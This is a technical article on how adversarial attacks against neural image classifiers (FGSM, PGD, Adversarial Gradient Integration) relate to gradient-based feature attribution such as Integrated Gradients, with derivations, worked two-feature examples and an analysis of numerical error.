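# Adversarial attacks and feature attribution: can the path of an attack explain a model's decision?

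## What an attack computes and what an attribution computes

Researchers apply adversarial attacks and feature attribution to trained machine-learning models, most often neural networks that classify images. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes the model give a different answer. Feature attribution assigns each feature of the input (each pixel, for an image) a number that measures how much it contributed to the model's output. Although attacks come from research on security and attributions from research on explaining predictions, both usually use the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input, so researchers have asked whether the path of an attack can explain the decision that the attack overturns.

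### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

An attribution can explain either a class's logit or its probability, and the choice matters. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worked with logits and pointed out that a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' logits fall.

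The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.13 when that probability is 0.88, and 0.69 when it is 0.5. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input, in the simplest case to raise the loss.

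The gradient with respect to the input is a list of $n$ slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the score (or the loss) changes when only that feature changes slightly. Backpropagation, which is used to train neural networks, computes all $n$ slopes in a single backward pass. For a linear score such as $S = 3x_1 - x_2$, the gradient is $(3, -1)$ everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient varies between inputs, so the gradient at one image is reliable only close to that image.

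### How an attack uses the gradient

An attacker first chooses a way to measure distance and a limit, $\epsilon$. The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single feature, so a limit of 8 on pixel values from 0 to 255 lets every pixel change by up to 8. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. An l2 limit allows a large change to one pixel if the others hardly change.

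Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient and one step. With $J$ for the loss and $y$ for the correct label, the change to the input is

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method moves every feature by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and his co-authors used a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. If the model has $n$ weights of average size $m$, a perturbation that matches the sign of each weight changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of features even when $\epsilon$ stays fixed. With 10,000 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the output shifts by 10. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough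 for the same calculation to apply.

Their experiments confirmed this for the models of the time. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. For this linear model, the method gives the exact worst case. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout neural network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered by the same amount, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

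One step is still a gamble on the gradient staying roughly constant all the way to the limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones and takes a new gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness. Their update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

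where $L$ is again the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, an operation that returns a point outside the distance limit to the nearest point inside it. As a loop, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
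4. Pull back any feature that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. The attacker must also clip values to the valid range, for example 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.
5. Return to step 2 unless the stopping rule applies.

The attack may stop after a fixed number of steps, when the loss stops rising, or when the model's answer first changes. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 under a limit of 0.3. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained against 7 steps of 2 under a limit of 8. The steps could add up to more than the limit in both cases (0.4 against 0.3, 14 against 8), so the projection can change the attack's path. The extra steps make the attack more effective. A CIFAR10 network that the group had trained to resist attacks classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly,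 56.1% after the one-step method and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD.

The loop's starting point matters when reading the path as an explanation, because PGD from a random point leaves a gap between the original input and the first point visited. Without the random start, the path begins at the input. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library of attacks, lists this variant as the basic iterative method.

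Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and ran it until the loss levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly, but the endpoints lay about as far apart as random points within the perturbation limit, at angles close to 90 degrees. Two runs can therefore succeed equally well and change the pixels in nearly unrelated ways. PGD was used here to maximize the loss rather than to find the nearest point where the model's answer changes, and the random starts caused part of the spread. Even so, we cannot assume that a model and an image determine a single attack path.

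All the attacks so far are untargeted. They raise the loss for the correct class, and any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and changes the input to lower the loss for that class. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) targeted the class the network considered least likely, to get stranger mistakes than the untargeted method gives, such as a dog classified as an airplane.

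The choice of distance also changes how each step is divided among the features. Signed-gradient steps suit the l-infinity limit. For l2, an attacker divides the gradient by its length, which keeps the proportions between features. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes this variant as the Fast Gradient L2 method. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the earlier score, $S = 3x_1 - x_2$. A signed step of 0.1 lowers $x_1$ by 0.1 and raises $x_2$ by 0.1, while an l2 step of length 0.1 lowers $x_1$ by about 0.095 and raises $x_2$ by only about 0.032.

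### How an attribution uses the gradient

Simonyan and colleagues computed a saliency map by taking the absolute value of the gradient of the class score at the image. For a colour image, they kept the largest value among each pixel's three colour channels. They interpreted the map in two ways, one of which was that the pixels with large values are those that need to change least to affect the score most. This interpretation resembles an attack, and they gave it a year before the fast gradient sign method appeared.

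A slope alone doesn't measure how much of the feature is present. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value, so feature $i$ receives $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. For $S = 3x_1 - x_2$ at the input $(1, 2)$, this gives 3 and −2. These add up to the score of 1, but this equality is not guaranteed when the function is nonlinear.

The saliency map and gradient times input can both fail where a function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for all larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so both methods give $x$ an attribution of zero, although only $x$ could have raised the output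 from 0 to 1. Researchers call this saturation. It can also happen in a confident classifier, which may have so much evidence for its answer that a small change in any one feature has no effect on the output.

Saturation can also stop an attack, because the signed step is zero where the gradient is exactly zero. If the gradient is tiny but nonzero, the sign function discards its magnitude and the attack still takes a full-size step, whereas a saliency map at that point would contain only tiny values.

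Integrated Gradients (IG), the remedy that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, collects the gradient over a whole route. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of the evidence (a black image, for instance), and IG averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \Delta_i \int_0^1 g_i(x' + \alpha \Delta) \, d\alpha$$

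Here $\Delta = x - x'$ is the difference between input and baseline, $\Delta_i$ is its entry for feature $i$, and $g_i = \partial F / \partial x_i$ is the slope of the explained score $F$ with respect to that feature. $\alpha$ is now the position along the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, rather than a step size. For the flat function with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output. In practice, a program adds up the gradient at a finite number of points, which Sundararajan and colleagues estimate at 20 to 300.

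The straight line is one option among many. For a general path $\gamma$ from baseline to input, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i(\alpha)} \, \frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha} \, d\alpha$$

A feature's share is calculated by multiplying the slope of $F$ for that feature by the feature's small movement at each point on the path, then adding up the products. By the chain rule, the shares of all the features always add up to the change in $F$ from one end of the path to the other. How that total is divided among the features depends on the path.

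The attribution also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, with $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, IG gives each feature $1/2$. From $(1, 0)$, it gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1, because only $x_2$ changes along the path. Both attributions are correct relative to their baselines.

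Since there is rarely a true attribution to check against, researchers judge methods partly by axioms, properties that a reasonable method should have. Four of them recur in this literature:

- Sensitivity: if input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. (A companion condition gives zero to any feature that the function ignores.)
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, however differently their builders wired them.
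- Completeness: the attributions sum to the difference in explained score between input and baseline.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

IG has all four properties. The plain gradient lacks sensitivity, as the flat function shows. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) caution in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that attributions can satisfy the axioms and still fail to give a useful explanation. This applies to every method here.

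### One gradient, two uses

The overlap between the procedures is exact at a single point. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, wrote it out for cross-entropy. If $f_c$ is the probability of the correct class, then

$$\nabla_x J = -\frac{1}{f_c} \nabla_x f_c$$

The factor $1/f_c$ is positive, so it does not change the direction, and the loss rises fastest in the direction opposite to the gradient used to explain the probability. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of this vector's components, while a saliency map uses only their absolute values.

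The attack and the attribution match less closely when the explained score is a logit $S_c$. Differentiating the logarithm of the softmax gives $\nabla_x J = -\nabla_x S_c + \sum_k P_k \nabla_x S_k$, so the attack also depends on the logits of the other classes, while an attribution of $S_c$ does not. The two vectors are related but need not point in the same direction.

The two procedures differ more in how they use the gradient. An attack uses it to choose how the input moves next, while a path attribution takes the movement as given and uses the gradient to calculate the resulting change in score. The signed step on $S = 3x_1 - x_2$ moved both features by 0.1 and lowered the score by 0.4, with 0.3 of the drop coming through $x_1$ and 0.1 through $x_2$. Judged by the perturbation alone, the two features would seem to matter equally. Only the product of movement and slope recovers their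 shares, so a picture of the pixels that an attack changed is not yet an attribution.

Liu and colleagues compared the IG sum with the update rule of the iterative attack and called the strategies similar. Both evaluate gradients at a series of points, but they are far from identical, because IG uses points on a line that the user fixed beforehand, whereas the attack uses each gradient to determine the next point. In the same survey, they also conclude that a clean-looking map may create an illusion that the model works well, even though the same gradients can be used to attack it.

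A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that receives a different answer and is meant to show what would have had to differ. Wang and colleagues treat it as the main alternative to feature attribution for explaining a single prediction, and describe it as a search for changes that are both minimal and meaningful. A targeted attack can take the same mathematical form, minimising the distance to the original input subject to the model giving the chosen answer, but its changes need not be meaningful. In the logistic regression on 3s and 7s, the model was very simple and the worst-case perturbation was exact, yet Goodfellow and colleagues found that a person could not readily connect the perturbation with the difference between the two digits. Attribution can also involve a counterfactual, through its baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan justified theirs by the way people assign blame,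 which is to compare what happened with what would have happened had the cause been absent.

### Three relations that are easy to confuse

Papers that join attacks to attributions do at least three separate things, and their titles often sound alike.

Some methods run an attack first, then use it to compute attribution scores for the original prediction. According to the review by Wang and colleagues, Adversarial Gradient Integration accumulates gradients over the steps towards an adversarial example, and Boundary-based Integrated Gradients uses the closest adversarial example as the baseline for IG.

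Other work uses an attribution to guide an attack. In the simplest case Liu and colleagues describe, the attacker computes the attribution map and perturbs the input in the opposite direction. If the attacker cannot see the model's gradients, they can fit a simple, interpretable model to the target's behaviour near the input, explain that model, and reverse the explanation. A successful attack shows that the attribution found features to which the model is vulnerable. It does not show how well the attribution divides the original score among the features, because the attack needs only a good direction in which to perturb the input.

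In a third case, the attack targets the attribution map itself, rather than producing the map or using it as a guide. The attacker changes the explanation while leaving the model's answer nearly untouched. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is well documented that such manipulation can produce arbitrary maps.

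## Adding up gradients along an attack path

The score being explained usually falls along the path from the original input to the adversarial example. A path integral of the gradient can divide this fall among the features, using the adversarial example as the baseline instead of a black image.

### The line-integral identity

Let $\gamma(t)$ trace the attack path as $t$ runs from 0 to 1, so that $\gamma(0) = x$ is the original input and $\gamma(1) = x^{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the adversarial example. By the chain rule, the explained score $F$ changes along the path at the rate

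$$\frac{d}{dt} F(\gamma(t)) = \sum_i g_i(\gamma(t)) \, \frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}$$

where $g_i$ is again the slope of $F$ for feature $i$. Integrating both sides leaves the total change in score on the left and one integral per feature on the right. Since the attack lowers the score, it is convenient to flip the sign and count a fall as positive:

$$a_i = -\int_0^1 g_i(\gamma(t)) \, \frac{d\gamma_i}{dt} \, dt, \qquad \sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x^{\mathrm{adv}})$$

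The attribution $a_i$ is positive if moving feature $i$ lowered the score overall. Following the path backwards, from the adversarial example to the original, gives the same numbers, so this is an ordinary path attribution of the original input.

The derivation does not depend on how the path was chosen. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) states the identity in the same generality and treats completeness as a property of the path integral. The identity therefore holds for an attack path, even though the attack uses the model's gradients to choose it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) also adapts its path to the model and satisfies completeness for the same reason. Kinks in the score usually don't break the identity either. Sundararajan and colleagues only require the score to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere,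 which covers ReLU networks, although the slopes are undefined if a path runs along a kink instead of crossing it.

### A two-feature illustration

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Let the score be $F = x_1 x_2$ and the input $(2, 1)$, and suppose the model's answer changes when the score falls to 0.75. The score starts at 2, so an attack that stops on the boundary lowers it by 1.25. The gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, which is $(1, 2)$ at the input.

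IG from zero follows the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$. Along this line, the slope averages 0.5 for the first feature and 1 for the second. Multiplying each average by the distance the feature moves gives $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ for the first and $1 \times 1 = 1$ for the second.

A signed-gradient attack lowers both features at the same rate, because both slopes are positive. After each has moved by $t$, the input is $(2 - t, 1 - t)$, and the score reaches 0.75 at $t = 0.5$. The attack ends at $(1.5, 0.5)$, with attributions

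$$a_1 = \int_0^{0.5} (1 - t)\, dt = 0.375, \qquad a_2 = \int_0^{0.5} (2 - t)\, dt = 0.875$$

Steepest descent moves each feature in proportion to its slope, so $x_2$ falls faster than $x_1$. Along this curve, $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ stays at 3, so the endpoint, where $x_1 x_2 = 0.75$, is near $(1.782, 0.421)$. Integrating $x_2 = \sqrt{x_1^2 - 3}$ over $x_1$ from 1.782 to 2 gives an attribution of about 0.162 for $x_1$, leaving about 1.088 for $x_2$.

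| Route | Baseline | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG from zero | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Signed-gradient path | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| Steepest descent | (1.782, 0.421) | 0.162 | 1.088 | 1.25 |
| Straight line from the steepest-descent endpoint | (1.782, 0.421) | 0.155 | 1.095 | 1.25 |

IG gives the features equal credit, while both attacks give most of the credit to $x_2$. IG divides the whole score of 2 relative to zero, whereas the attacks divide a drop of 1.25 relative to a nearby input. The signed attack and steepest descent also give different shares, mainly because they end at different points. Replacing the steepest-descent path with a straight line to the same endpoint changes each share by only about 0.007. The gradient can change direction much more sharply in a neural network, so the path may matter more there.

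All three routes to the boundary satisfy completeness, so completeness does not determine which division is best. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives an extreme example, using the same product and a path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ that first goes clockwise around the unit square $n$ times. Each lap adds 1 to the first feature's share and takes 1 from the second's, which gives $(0.5 + n, 0.5 - n)$. The total is always 1, but the individual shares can be as large as we like. An attack that steadily lowers the explained score along its whole path cannot make such loops, because returning to an earlier point would restore the score at that point.

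### The accumulation procedure

A program that runs the attack can compute the attribution as it goes:

1. Start at the original input with a total of zero for every feature.
2. Compute the gradient of the explained score at the current input.
3. Let the attack choose its next input, including any projection or clipping.
4. For each feature, multiply the slope from step 2 by the distance the feature actually moved, and subtract the product from that feature's total.
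5. Continue from the new input until the attack stops.
6. Add up the totals and compare the sum with $F(x) - F(x^{\mathrm{adv}})$.

*ABE* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents this loop as a general framework that accepts any attack update. *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu) uses the same accumulation, including the subtraction in step 4, with signed steps, but its steps increase the score of another class.

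If the attack begins at a random point near the input, the jump to that point is part of the path. Leaving it out makes the totals sum to the drop from the random point, which may differ from the drop from the original input. Projection can cause a similar mistake. If an attack tries to move a pixel by 2 but the distance limit allows only 1, the program has to multiply the slope by 1, the amount the pixel actually moves.

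The attack may follow the gradient of the loss, but step 2 uses the gradient of the explained score. If that score is the correct class's probability $P$, multiplying the loss gradient by $-P$ gives the score's gradient without a second backward pass. If the score is a logit, a second pass is generally necessary.

### Why no feature can count against the decision

Suppose the attack descends the explained score itself. Under steepest descent, feature $i$ moves at the rate $-g_i$, and the two minus signs cancel. Under signed-gradient steps, taken small enough to treat as continuous, it moves at the rate $-\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. The attributions are therefore

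$$a_i^{\text{steepest}} = \int g_i^2 \, dt, \qquad a_i^{\text{signed}} = \int |g_i| \, dt$$

with both integrals running over the duration of the attack. Neither can be negative. The same holds for any rule that always moves each feature against its own slope, because every movement then lowers the score or leaves it unchanged.

These formulas also show how the two attacks divide each small drop in score among the features. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) write path methods in a general form that splits each change in score according to weights on the features (*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*). Steepest descent gives feature $i$ the weight $g_i^2 / \sum_j g_j^2$, and signed steps give it $|g_i| / \sum_j |g_j|$. Squaring favours the features with the largest slopes, which is part of the reason steepest descent gives $x_2$ more in the illustration. Myana and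 colleagues describe *IDGI* (2023), a method that modifies existing path attributions, as weighting by the squared gradient. Steepest descent produces the same weights because it moves each feature in proportion to its gradient. They describe IG as weighting roughly by the gradient, which is exact only where every feature moves by the same amount in the same direction.

Zhu and colleagues show that the signed step produces the largest first-order change in score under an l-infinity limit, equal to the step size times the sum of the absolute slopes. They consider it fair to move every feature by the same amount. This makes sense for pixels, which share a scale. But in a table with age in years and income in dollars, changing the unit of one column would change its attribution.

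Whether the result applies to an attack depends on which score is being explained. Untargeted attacks on cross-entropy move features in directions that lower the correct class's probability, so the result applies when that probability is the explained score, but it may not apply when the score is a logit. With more than two classes, raising the probability of a wrong class can also move a feature in a direction that raises the explained probability, so the method of Pan and colleagues can produce negative values. An l2 projection can also make a step's term negative by moving a feature back towards its original value. An l-infinity projection can shorten or cancel a feature's move but not reverse it, so the terms stay non-negative.

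The lack of negative values loses information. For the earlier score $3x_1 - x_2$ at $(1, 2)$, IG from zero gives 3 and −2, so $x_2$ counts against the score. An attack lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$, and gives both a positive share. This is correct relative to the adversarial example, in which $x_2$ is higher and lowers the score more. But the attack map does not show that $x_2$ was already lowering the score in the original. The sign of an attribution can be informative in practice. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions at the edges of lesions and negative ones in the interiors, a contrast that a path descending the explained score could not have produced. They took the contrast to mean that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion.

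Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, argue that it is better for attributions not to cancel each other out. Their "No-Cancellation Completeness" requires the absolute attributions to sum to the absolute change in score. They trained a small network to separate points in two interlocking half-moons and found that IG gave some points a large positive attribution for one coordinate and a large negative one for the other, although the network's output was nearly the same across the region. The attributions summed to the correct total, but their large individual values were an effect of the straight path. An attack path that descends the explained score satisfies the condition because all its terms have the same sign.

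They also claim to prove that a path between two fixed inputs satisfies the condition exactly when it is a geodesic, a shortest path under a measure of length based on the model's gradient. They acknowledge that this measure is degenerate. The theorem fails for the linear score $x_1 - x_2$. Between $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, every path gives attributions of 2 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 3 while the score changes by 1, so no path satisfies the condition. An attack on this score avoids the cancellation only because its endpoint is not fixed, so it can lower $x_1$ and raise $x_2$. The cancellation in the half-moons looks like an artefact, whereas in the linear score it reflects two features that push the score in opposite directions. Descending the explained score removes both kinds of cancellation.

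### Linear models

In a linear score $F = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the slopes are the constant weights $w_i$. An attack of duration $t$ gives feature $i$ an attribution of $t|w_i|$ with signed steps and $t w_i^2$ with steepest descent. Both attacks rank the features by absolute weight, but they divide the drop in score differently. For $3x_1 - x_2$, the first feature receives three quarters of the drop with signed steps and nine tenths with steepest descent.

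The input $x$ appears in neither formula. Its distance from the boundary affects how long the attack runs, and so the total, but the features are ranked the same for every input. The same is true when explaining the probability of a logistic regression, because the slope of the probability is the weight times a factor that all features share. For the classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, an attack path would therefore rank the pixels identically for every digit, except where clipping stops a pixel from moving beyond black or white. This ranking shows which pixels the model is sensitive to in general, but very little about why it classified a particular digit as a 3.

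By contrast, IG gives feature $i$ the value $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which depends on the input but is zero wherever the input matches the baseline. Salek and Enguehard show a photograph of black jets for which IG from a black image assigns little importance to the jets, even though they are the objects the model is classifying. An attack can change those pixels, so it can give them credit.

### Attributing the loss

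The identity also lets us describe attacks in terms of attributions. If we attribute the loss $\ell$ instead of the class score, and count a rise as positive, the attributions along any curve from $x$ to $x'$ sum to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$. Since $\ell(x)$ is fixed, an untargeted attack that searches for the highest loss within the distance limit is also searching for the $x'$ with the largest total loss attribution. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, used this fact to connect adversarial training with training for stable attributions.

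In the illustration, let the loss be $-x_1 x_2$ and let each feature move by at most 0.5. The smallest product within the limit is 0.75, at $(1.5, 0.5)$. Along the path to this point, the loss attributions are 0.375 for $x_1$ and 0.875 for $x_2$. They sum to 1.25, and no other permitted input has a higher total.

However, the attack maximises only the sum of the attributions. Chen and colleagues warn that large positive and negative attributions can cancel, so a small sum does not mean small attributions. They also prove that cancellation is not a problem for one-layer models with an l-infinity limit of $\epsilon$ and a suitable loss, such as two-class cross-entropy. For these models, replacing the sum of attributions with the sum of their absolute values leaves the worst case unchanged. Each feature moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction reduces the margin of the correct answer, and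 the total reduction is $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which uses the same absolute weights as before.

Some methods, such as *MFABA* (2023), add up the gradient of the loss along the attack path and present the result as an explanation of the prediction. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the probability $P$ multiplied by $-1/P$. This factor is the same for every feature at a given point, but its size grows from about 1.14 to 2 as $P$ falls from 0.88 to 0.5. Features that matter late in the attack therefore receive more weight than they would in an attribution of the probability, so the two attributions can rank features differently.

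### Numerical error

The accumulation procedure treats each slope as constant for a whole step, which is only an approximation when the score is nonlinear. If the signed attack in the illustration moves each feature by 0.5 in a single step, the procedure gives the features 0.5 and 1, a total of 1.5, but the true drop is 1.25. With two steps of 0.25, the second step uses the gradient at $(1.75, 0.75)$, and the attributions become 0.4375 and 0.9375, a total of 1.375. In general, $n$ equal steps overshoot the true drop by $0.25/n$ because both slopes shrink during each step, while the procedure keeps using their starting values.

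Zhu and colleagues overlook this in their proof of completeness. They write the score after each step as exactly the score before it plus the gradient times the movement, which would give a drop of 1.5 in the one-step case. Completeness holds exactly for the integral but only approximately for the sum that a program computes, with an error that approaches zero as the steps shrink.

A large step can even give a share the wrong sign. In the illustration, one signed step of size 3 moves the input from $(2, 1)$ to $(-1, -2)$, where the score is 2 again. The procedure gives shares of 3 and 6, but the exact shares along that line are −1.5 and 1.5. The computed terms cannot be negative when every step moves against the slope at its starting point, however the score changes during the step.

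*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a bound for a straight segment divided into $m$ parts, with one gradient taken at the end of each part. The error is at most

$$\frac{L \lVert \Delta \rVert^2}{2m}$$

where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the length of the segment and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change with distance. In the illustration $L = 1$ and $\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 = 0.5$, so the bound is $0.25/m$, exactly the error found above. We rarely know $L$ for a neural network, and there is no finite $L$ across a kink where the gradient jumps. The bound does explain why long steps are so costly: doubling the length of a segment quadruples the possible error.

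A user can detect the error by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference between the scores at the two ends of the path. The second score should come from the point where the attack stopped, which may lie past the boundary. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check for IG, and they suggest using more steps if the two numbers disagree. They usually used 20 to 300 steps, which brought the numbers within 5% of each other, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. In the illustration, four steps reduce the error to 5%.

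A matching total is necessary but does not guarantee accurate shares. For example, with the score $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, a single signed step of 0.5 moves the input from $(2, 1)$ to $(1.5, 1.5)$. The procedure attributes 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, which add up to the true drop of 3. The exact shares are 1.75 and 1.25, but the two errors cancel in the total. A safer check is to recompute the attribution with twice as many gradient evaluations and see whether the individual values change.

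Smaller attack steps reduce the error, but they can also change the path and the endpoint, so the user measures something slightly different. Dividing each existing step into parts and computing extra gradients along it reduces the error without changing the path. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* notes that changing the speed of travel along a fixed path does not affect the exact integral, so any difference that results is numerical error.

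Better use of the gradients can avoid many of those extra evaluations. *MFABA* averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, which requires only one more gradient over the whole path than the basic procedure. In the illustration, averaging $(1, 2)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$ gives the exact attributions in one step, as does taking the gradient at the midpoint. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) points out that the midpoint rule needs no more gradients than the basic one and has a smaller error on smooth scores. However, an attack has often already computed the gradients at the start of each step, so the midpoint gradients may require extra computation. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) instead chooses the sample points to minimise an estimate of the error, which grows with the square of the spacing and with how fast the gradient is changing.

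For some models the sum can be exact. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, built a network for graph data whose logits are polynomials in the input. They used Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses the positions and weights of $m$ sample points so that it integrates any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly. With one point it is the midpoint rule. The slopes of $x_1 x_2$ have degree 1 along a line, so a single gradient was enough for that function. Their network needs $2^{L-1}$ points for $L$ blocks of layers. The exactness guarantee does not cover ordinary ReLU networks or probabilities after a softmax.

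A program can also make the total match the drop in score by measuring the actual change in score at each step and dividing it among the features, as in the general form that Myana and colleagues use. With two signed steps and weights based on absolute slopes, the illustration gives about 0.398 and 0.852. These sum to the correct total of 1.25, but each is off by 0.023. Because the total matches at any step size, comparing it with the drop in score no longer reveals these errors, and the user has to rely on using smaller steps.

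## Choosing how the path moves

The accumulation procedure works with any rule for moving the input, so anyone who builds a method on it has to pick one. Published methods differ in which quantity's gradient they use to move the input and which quantity's gradient they add up, and the two quantities can be different.

### Adversarial Gradient Integration

Pan and colleagues presented Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) in 2021 to remove two choices that IG leaves to the user, the baseline and the straight-line path. They saw no good reason to prefer a black image to white noise as the baseline if neither carries any signal. AGI instead uses an adversarial attack to find both the endpoint and the path.

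AGI treats a classification as a series of comparisons. A model that recognises a koala has also told it apart from a polecat, a roll of toilet tissue and every other class it knows. For each false class, AGI runs a targeted attack and records how the true class's score changes on the way:

1. Pick a false class $i$ at random.
2. At the current input, compute two gradients, one for the false class's score $f_i$ and one for the true class's score $f_t$.
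3. Move every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises $f_i$.
4. For each feature, multiply this movement by the slope of $f_t$ from step 2 and subtract the product from the feature's total.
5. Return to step 2 until the model answers $i$ or the attack reaches its step limit.
6. Start again from the original input with another false class, and add up the totals from all the attacks.

For one false class, feature $j$ therefore receives

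$$\mathrm{AGI}_j^{(i)} = -\epsilon \sum_{\text{steps}} \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_j} \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

If the model has two classes and the scores are probabilities, the two slopes are equal and opposite, so the formula reduces to $\epsilon$ times the sum of $|\partial f_t / \partial x_j|$, the signed-gradient attribution derived earlier.

For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Pan and colleagues used a step of 0.05, 20 false classes and at most 20 steps per class, so one explanation can require up to 400 steps and 800 gradients. Each explanation took about 15 seconds on a GTX 1080 graphics card, or less than a second when they ran the attacks in parallel.

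An attack that reaches the step limit before the model predicts class $i$ still contributes to the sum. The published algorithm also sets no limit on distance, so a feature can change by as much as 1 over 20 steps. Pan and colleagues define a targeted adversarial example as the closest input that the model assigns to the target class, but their loop stops at the first input assigned to that class.

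They sampled 20 classes because attacking all 999 would take too much computation. They argue that many comparisons share information, since whatever separates a Labrador from a cat probably also separates a shepherd dog from a cat. The maps became clearer as the sample grew from one class to ten, and changed little after that.

The map for a single false class can be informative on its own. In one photograph of a koala on a tree, the comparison with toilet tissue highlighted only the animal, while the comparison with a polecat also highlighted part of the trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest that the trunk counts against a polecat because polecats don't live in trees. This is a guess about the model based on one picture, but it shows the kind of question that only a targeted path can address.

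### How far AGI's derivation holds

Pan and colleagues derive AGI from three claims: the gradients of all classes cancel, the attack's path is straight in the network's last feature layer, and the summed maps match IG.

Cancellation is true of probabilities. They always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and the true class's gradient is minus the sum of all the others. Logits have no such constraint. Consider an invented model with two features and three classes, whose logits are

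$$S_A = x_1 + x_2, \qquad S_B = 1 - x_1, \qquad S_C = x_1 - x_2$$

At the input $(1, 1)$ the logits are 2, 0 and 0, and the model predicts A with a probability of about 0.79. An attack that increases the logit of C does so by raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$ at the same rate. After each has moved by 1, the attack reaches the boundary, where the logit of C equals that of A. The logit of A stays at 2 throughout, so attributing it gives −1 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, a total of zero, even though the attack has reached the boundary.

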